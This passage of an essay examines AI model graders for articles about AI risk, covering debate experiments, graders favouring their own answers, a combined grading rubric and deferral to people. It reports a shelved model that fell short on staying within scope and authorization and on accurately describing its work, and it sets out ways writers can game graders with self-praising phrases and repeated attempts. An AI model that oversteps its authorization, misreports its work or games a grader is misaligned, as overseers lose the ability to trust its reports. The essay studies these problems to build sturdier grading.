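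The correction does work for many of the checks that the second view requires, such as whether an article names the source of an estimate, gives the survey's date and copies the figure correctly. The answers to these questions aren't in dispute, so people can label a few hundred examples, measure the grader's mistakes and adjust the score. Under the fourth view, they can do the same for short-term forecasts once the outcomes are known.

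### Debate between AI systems

Another way to help a grader is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of it, since a false claim may be harder to defend than to expose. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this with 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those beliefs. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

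Each person first judged a claim true or false. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides for three rounds or a single copy that argued for one randomly chosen side. Afterward, they judged the claim again.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI systems debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI system argues for a random side | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over a single adviser was clear for people with mainstream beliefs, but for sceptics it could have been due to chance. People also remained overconfident. Their Brier score after a debate was 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always claiming to be 50% sure. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so the result for people covers only COVID-19.

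The single-adviser result is a warning for anyone who plans to have people review a model grader's verdicts. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the people who had started with the right answer still had it at the end. A reviewer who reads one confident explanation from a model grader is in much the same position.

The COVID-19 claims were settled, although many people disputed them. Experts had checked each claim against scientific papers, so the researchers knew that people had moved towards the truth. If a debate raised a reader's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 1% to 10%, nobody could say whether the reader had learned something or had been swayed by a more persuasive debater. The debaters would also face a different task, because both sides on AI risk can cite real evidence and informed people who agree with them, whereas one side in the COVID-19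 study had to argue against the evidence.

A debate also pushes the judge to name a winner. In the study by Radharapu and colleagues, every model was less neutral on unsolved questions after a debate than when it answered them directly. Debate could be more useful for collecting each side's best arguments on a contested claim, without declaring a winner.

### Graders and their makers

AI companies build most of the models used as graders, and those companies have a stake in what the public believes about AI risk. Graders probably favour their own answers. Philipp and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts on its own answers with other model families' verdicts on the same answers. Four of the five models graded their own answers more favourably, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4 to 12 points.

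Some of this may be general leniency. A grader that passed 10 points more of *everyone's* answers would also seem to favour itself by 10 points in this comparison. Krumdick and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they compared how the same graders treated their own and other models' responses. On average, the graders passed a larger share of their own wrong answers than of other models'. This is probably because a model that has learned a false claim will tend to repeat it when answering and accept it when grading. On AI risk, a grader could similarly favour texts that share its assumptions, even if its maker did not intend this.

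Favouring one's own answers is still different from favouring one's maker's position. To test for the second, researchers could write matched texts that support the positions of two companies, A and B, and give them to both companies' graders. Invented scores show what to look for:

| | Texts supporting A's position | Texts supporting B's position |
|---|---|---|
| A's grader | 80 | 70 |
| B's grader | 74 | 72 |

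If A's texts were simply better, both graders should prefer them by about the same amount. A's grader prefers them by 10 points and B's grader by 2, so 8 points come from the choice of grader. The test can't show which of the two graders is biased.

The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. A company might want to play down the danger to avoid regulation, but Anthropic's chief executive has publicly estimated the risk at 25%, so a grader that reflected its maker's views could just as easily overstate the risk.

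Using graders from several companies, as the FACTS project does, dilutes the bias of any one of them but may not improve accuracy much. When Philipp and colleagues searched for the best majority-vote panel of models, the winning panel of five had a kappa of 0.695 against the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. A panel also can't remove a bias that all the companies share, such as wanting readers to believe that AI companies can manage the risk themselves. To detect a shared bias, researchers would need to compare the models' grades with those of people outside the companies, including worried and sceptical experts.

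## One passage on AI risk graded under each view

Here is an invented passage of the kind that a columnist might have published in December 2026:

> AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 5%. Experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Scientists agree that AI threatens human survival, but superforecasters have shown the risk to be below 1%. No company has ever held back a model over safety tests. AI will probably not cause a catastrophe this century.

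The passage sounds well informed, and several of its claims start from real research, but it does badly under all five views. The last column of the table uses the panel of ten invented experts from the first section, who put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. For simplicity, their figures stand for both extinction and catastrophe.

| Claim | Grade only what is checkable | Report expert opinion | Weigh the evidence | Score probabilities | Record disagreement |
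|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers say 5% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Experts see a 23% chance | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Scientists agree on the threat | Wrong | Wrong | Agreement: wrong. Threat: partly supported | Agreement: wrong. Threat: needs a number | Agreement: wrong. Threat: 8 or 4 of 10 accept it |
| Superforecasters have shown the risk is below 1% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | "Shown": wrong. Forecast: wait until 2100 | "Shown": wrong. 2 of 10 put the risk below 1% |
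| No company has held back a model | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Probably no catastrophe | Not graded | Marked down | Partly supported | No score without a number | 8 accept, 1 rejects, 1 could go either way |

Three of the claims get the same verdict under all five views. The views differ over how to grade contested claims, but these three are about what a survey found or what companies have done, which a grader can look up.

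### The 5% and the 23%

The 5% is the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey to a question that covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. The columnist leaves out all of this, including the date. A lenient grader might accept the sentence as shorthand. Under the fifth view, graders who differed on this would be disagreeing about how strict the rubric is, so the organisers should settle it before they publish any grades.

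The columnist could have used the same answers to write "AI researchers put the risk at 16%." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question and that their mean was 16.2%. A few very high answers can raise a mean a lot without moving the median. The 16% sentence would be just as incomplete as the columnist's version, and its figure would be more than three times as high.

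That study also shows why a grader should check who answered. Its researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question before the event began. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come, but that may not explain the whole gap, because they also saw slightly different wording, picked from bands instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

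Experts expected 23% of a forecasting panel to choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, but the columnist presents that share as a probability. A reader who takes "rapid" in its everyday sense would also wrongly conclude that most experts expected little to change. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* quotes the scenarios that panellists had to choose between. Even in the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would have taken an experienced person eight hours in 2025. No scenario described less progress, though panellists who expected less could choose "slow" as the closest match.

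The date also matters because the panel answered in the summer of 2025. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports another early forecast, a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. A columnist who quoted the 60% in December 2026 would mislead readers despite copying the source correctly.

### A settled claim inside a contested subject

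One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim "No company has ever held back a model over safety tests." Reuters reported one on September 28, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which appears to be a copy of the Reuters story, reports that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns researchers had raised during internal testing.

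Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. With this confirmation, the grader's verdict no longer depends on a newspaper's unnamed sources.

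Earlier cases are less clear:

- In 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as saying that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests". The company was waiting to run tests, so this isn't quite a case of bad results holding back a model.
- In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal tests had left OpenAI unable to rule out "critical" hacking abilities. This fits the claim better, although OpenAI slowed the release and did not cancel it.
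- OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training after an incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer. But this was a pause in training, and an incident prompted it.

A strict grader could argue about any of these, but GPT-6.1 Astra alone refutes the claim. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who thinks the idea is silly should give the sentence the same grade. A grader who treated every sentence about AI risk as contested would miss the error. So might a model grader that relied on training data from before August 2026 and didn't search for news.

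If the columnist overcorrected and wrote "AI companies hold back unsafe models," that claim would also fail, because one company's decision doesn't show what the others do or what OpenAI will do next time.

### Where the verdicts differ

**Scientists agree that AI threatens human survival.** The columnist may have had in mind the May 2023 statement signed by many prominent AI scientists. As Field quotes it, the statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign that. The signatures show that many scientists take the risk seriously, but they don't show agreement among scientists in general. Grace and colleagues describe a "lack of apparent consensus" among AI experts about the future of AI. But they found broad agreement that research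 on reducing the risks should get a higher priority, which the columnist could have reported.

A grader using any of the five views would therefore reject the word "agree". Under the first two, the grader has nothing more to grade. Under the third, the grader also asks whether AI threatens human survival, and finds limited evidence but considerable expert support, so the claim gets partial credit. Under the fourth, the writer has to say how large the threat is. Under the fifth, eight of the ten experts accept the claim if "threat" means a chance of at least 1%, and four accept it if it means at least 10%. The organisers would have to define "threat" before publishing a useful split.

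**Superforecasters have shown the risk to be below 1%.** Their median forecast in the 2022 tournament was a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but a forecast doesn't show anything about the risk until the outcome is known. Under the first view, a grader can therefore mark the sentence wrong without deciding how big the risk is. A grader who follows the second view would also object that the sentence leaves out how much superforecasters disagreed. Under the third, the claim fails because a track record built mostly on geopolitics is weak evidence about extinction. Under the last two, graders treat "the risk is below 1%" as a separate claim, which has no outcome yet and which only two of the ten experts would accept.

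**AI will probably not cause a catastrophe this century.** Graders who follow the first view leave only this claim ungraded. Those who follow the second take off points because the columnist states a contested forecast as fact without saying who holds it.

The third view is harder to apply here. Most experts would probably accept "probably not", because the median estimate was well below 50% in every survey described above that asked experts about extinction or mass death from AI, including the survey of AI safety leaders. But the evidence is thin, and a grader who used the IPCC's rules would object to any likelihood word. Partial credit seems fair to me. The grade also depends on what "catastrophe" means. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI was unlikely to kill more than 10% of humanity but likely to cause a much smaller disaster by 2050. If that smaller disaster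 counts, the columnist's claim contradicts expert opinion.

Under the fourth view, the sentence has no single score because "probably not" covers every probability below 50%. The columnist's Brier score could be anything from 0 to 0.25 if no catastrophe happens, and anything from 0.25 to 1 if one does. Under the fifth view, eight experts accept the sentence, the one at 90% rejects it, and the one at 50% could accept or reject it.

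### A combined rubric

Each view handles some of these sentences well and others badly. The first can't say anything about the closing forecast, and the fourth would leave readers waiting until 2100. A rubric can combine them if the grader first works out what kind of sentence it is looking at:

| Kind of sentence | Test | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Record of an event | Does the record confirm it? | First view |
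| Report of belief | Does it match the question that people answered and the result? | Second view |
| Claim about a mechanism | Is the wording as strong as the evidence, and no stronger? | Third view |
| Forecast | Does it give a probability, a deadline and a definition of the event? | Fourth view |
| Value judgement | Does the writer present it as a judgement? | No accuracy score |

The grader then works through the text in this order:

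1. Split the text into claims, but keep each opinion attached to the person who holds it.
2. Label each claim with one of the five kinds and apply the test.
3. Check the date, the wording and the population. A survey result passes only if a reader can tell when people answered, what they were asked and who they were.
4. Count cases of false consensus and false balance separately, and read the whole text once for any major camp that it leaves out.
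5. Refer unclear cases to a person. If qualified people still disagree after they have fixed mistakes and vague wording, publish the split, as the fifth view recommends.

The grader marks each claim as pass, fail, pending or referred. A forecast that meets its test stays pending until the deadline, when the grader scores the probability. I would leave out half marks, and the next study shows why.

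False consensus and false balance need separate counts. Suppose the columnist wrote "Scientists agree that AI threatens human survival" and then "Some say a company has held back a model over safety tests, while others deny it." The first sentence invents agreement, and the second treats something OpenAI has confirmed as disputed. A single score for slant that counted one fault as +1 and the other as −1 would total zero, so the text would look balanced.

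Under this rubric, all six of the columnist's claims fail, with one case of false consensus and none of false balance. The closing forecast fails because it has no probability and doesn't define "catastrophe". The columnist could fix both problems without changing their mind about AI.

### Letting the grader defer

The rubric's last step requires a model grader to detect when its grade is uncertain. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, January 2026) tested a simple way to do this. Qwen 2.5 72B graded short answers that school students gave to science questions, using the question, a reference answer and the grading rules. It graded each answer ten times, and the system kept the grade only if a large enough share of the runs agreed. Otherwise, the answer went to a person.

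Deng and colleagues raised the required share from 55% to 95%. With ten runs, 95% means that all ten have to agree. They tried this with two labels (correct or incorrect), with three, and with five, which included "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant":

| | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded by the model, 55% rule | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 77.4% | 59.3% |
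| Answers graded by the model, 95% rule | 85.6% | 54% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 81.1% | 64.1% |

We can work out how well the model had done on the answers that the stricter rule handed over. With two labels, its accuracy on them was

(0.774 × 98.2 − 0.811 × 85.6) ÷ (98.2 − 85.6) ≈ 52%,

which is about as good as tossing a coin, so those were sensible answers to give to a person. With five labels, the same calculation gives about 53%. That is far better than random guessing among five options, so people would spend much of their time regrading answers that the model had already got right. For an article with 25 claims, the strict rule would send a person about four claims with two labels and 11 or 12 with five.

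More labels also made the grader less accurate overall. Before any deferral, accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model often graded too generously, and frequently labeled irrelevant answers "partially correct". This is why the combined rubric uses yes-or-no questions and gives no half marks. The model is old and a newer one would probably do better, but I expect extra labels to cause some trouble for any grader.

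Deferral has a more serious limit on contested claims. Even when all ten runs agreed, the model was wrong on about 19% of the answers with two labels. Repeating a question only tests whether the model's grade is stable, and a stable grade can be wrong. If a grader has learned one camp's assumptions about AI, it may reject "AI will probably not cause a catastrophe" in all ten runs and never defer.

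The rubric therefore needs reasons for referral that don't depend on the model's consistency. A claim should go to a person if good sources contradict each other, or if the verdict depends on an undefined word such as "catastrophe" or "threatens". People should also check a random sample of the claims on which every run agreed, because the deferral rule will never refer those claims, even when the verdict is wrong.

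Deng and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an answer changed its grade, and found that swapping in synonyms affected grades the most. I would give this result little weight. In one of their two examples, the synonym software changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", so the grader was right to reject the new answer. In the other, the software produced near-gibberish, but the grader's output also included a false claim that the student had mentioned quartz.

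### The passage rewritten

Here is a version that passes:

> In a late-2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields who answered a similar question in February 2026, the median was 25%. In mid-2025, experts on an AI forecasting panel predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress best matched a "rapid" scenario, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding new cures for cancer. Their average prediction was 23%. Scientists disagree about how much AI threatens human survival. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Nobody has shown which figure is closer to the truth. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026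 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in internal safety tests. I think there is a 4% chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

Every claim passes except the columnist's own forecast, which is pending. The safety leaders' 25% estimate wasn't in the original, but without it every estimate in the passage would be 5% or lower, and readers wouldn't learn that a well-informed group is much more worried.

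The new version is about three times as long, which is a drawback for a newspaper. A columnist short of space could drop the 23% figure, since it takes 30-odd words to explain and readers learn little about the risk from it.

But the rewrite is no vaguer than the original. A critic could refute any sentence by finding a different number in the survey, a scientific consensus the columnist had missed, or evidence that OpenAI released the model in October after all. The closing forecast is more definite than before, since a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016 if there is no catastrophe and about 0.92 if there is one.

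The columnist also hasn't had to change their view of the risk. A more worried writer could replace 4% with 40%, keep the rest, and get the same grade today.

### Two ways to game the rubric

A writer could hedge everything by replacing the whole passage with "Some experts believe AI may pose serious risks, though others disagree, and much remains uncertain." This sentence takes no position on how serious the risks are, but nothing in it is false, so it would score 100% if the grade were simply the share of claims that pass.

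To discourage empty hedging, a grader can give no credit for a sentence that would be true whatever the evidence showed. "Some experts believe AI may pose serious risks" would be true whether two experts believed it or all of them did. "Scientists disagree about how much AI threatens human survival" can be graded, because a survey could show that they agree. A publisher who wants a single number could give 1 point for a pass, −1 for a fail, and 0 for an empty hedge or a pending forecast. Over the original six topics, the columnist's first version would score −6, the hedged version 0 and the rewrite 5. As with the abstention penalty under the first view, a writer would raise their expected score by making a definite statement whenever they were more than 50% sure of it.

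Graders should also mark down a response for hedging a settled claim. "Some reports suggest that OpenAI may have shelved a model" counts as false balance, because the company has confirmed it.

A grading model can credit a student with an explanation that appears only in the reference answer. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with the single word "solution". The model rejected most of these, but it marked 4.6% correct and another 5% partially correct. In one case it praised the student for explaining that two cups had the same mass because their contents had the same concentration, an explanation it had taken from the reference answer. Deng and colleagues also tried answers that only praised their own quality. The model rejected about 95% of these and gave some of the rest partial credit.

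A columnist could use the same trick by writing "As the well-known 2023 survey of AI researchers makes clear, the risk deserves attention." The sentence cites the survey but reports none of its findings. A grader with the survey open might fill in the 5% figure and pass the claim anyway. Phrases such as "this carefully balanced summary" might also help the column pass.

To prevent this, the rubric can require the grader to quote the exact words that satisfy each check, and a simple program can confirm that those words appear in the text. If the grader can't quote a number, a date and a group of people, the survey claim fails. Before grading, the program can also remove sentences that describe the text's own quality.

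The success rates in this study were low, but a writer who can see the grades could try 50 versions and publish the one that scores best. Developers who train a model on the grades do much the same thing automatically, so people should regularly read some of the highest-scoring texts as well as the unclear ones.
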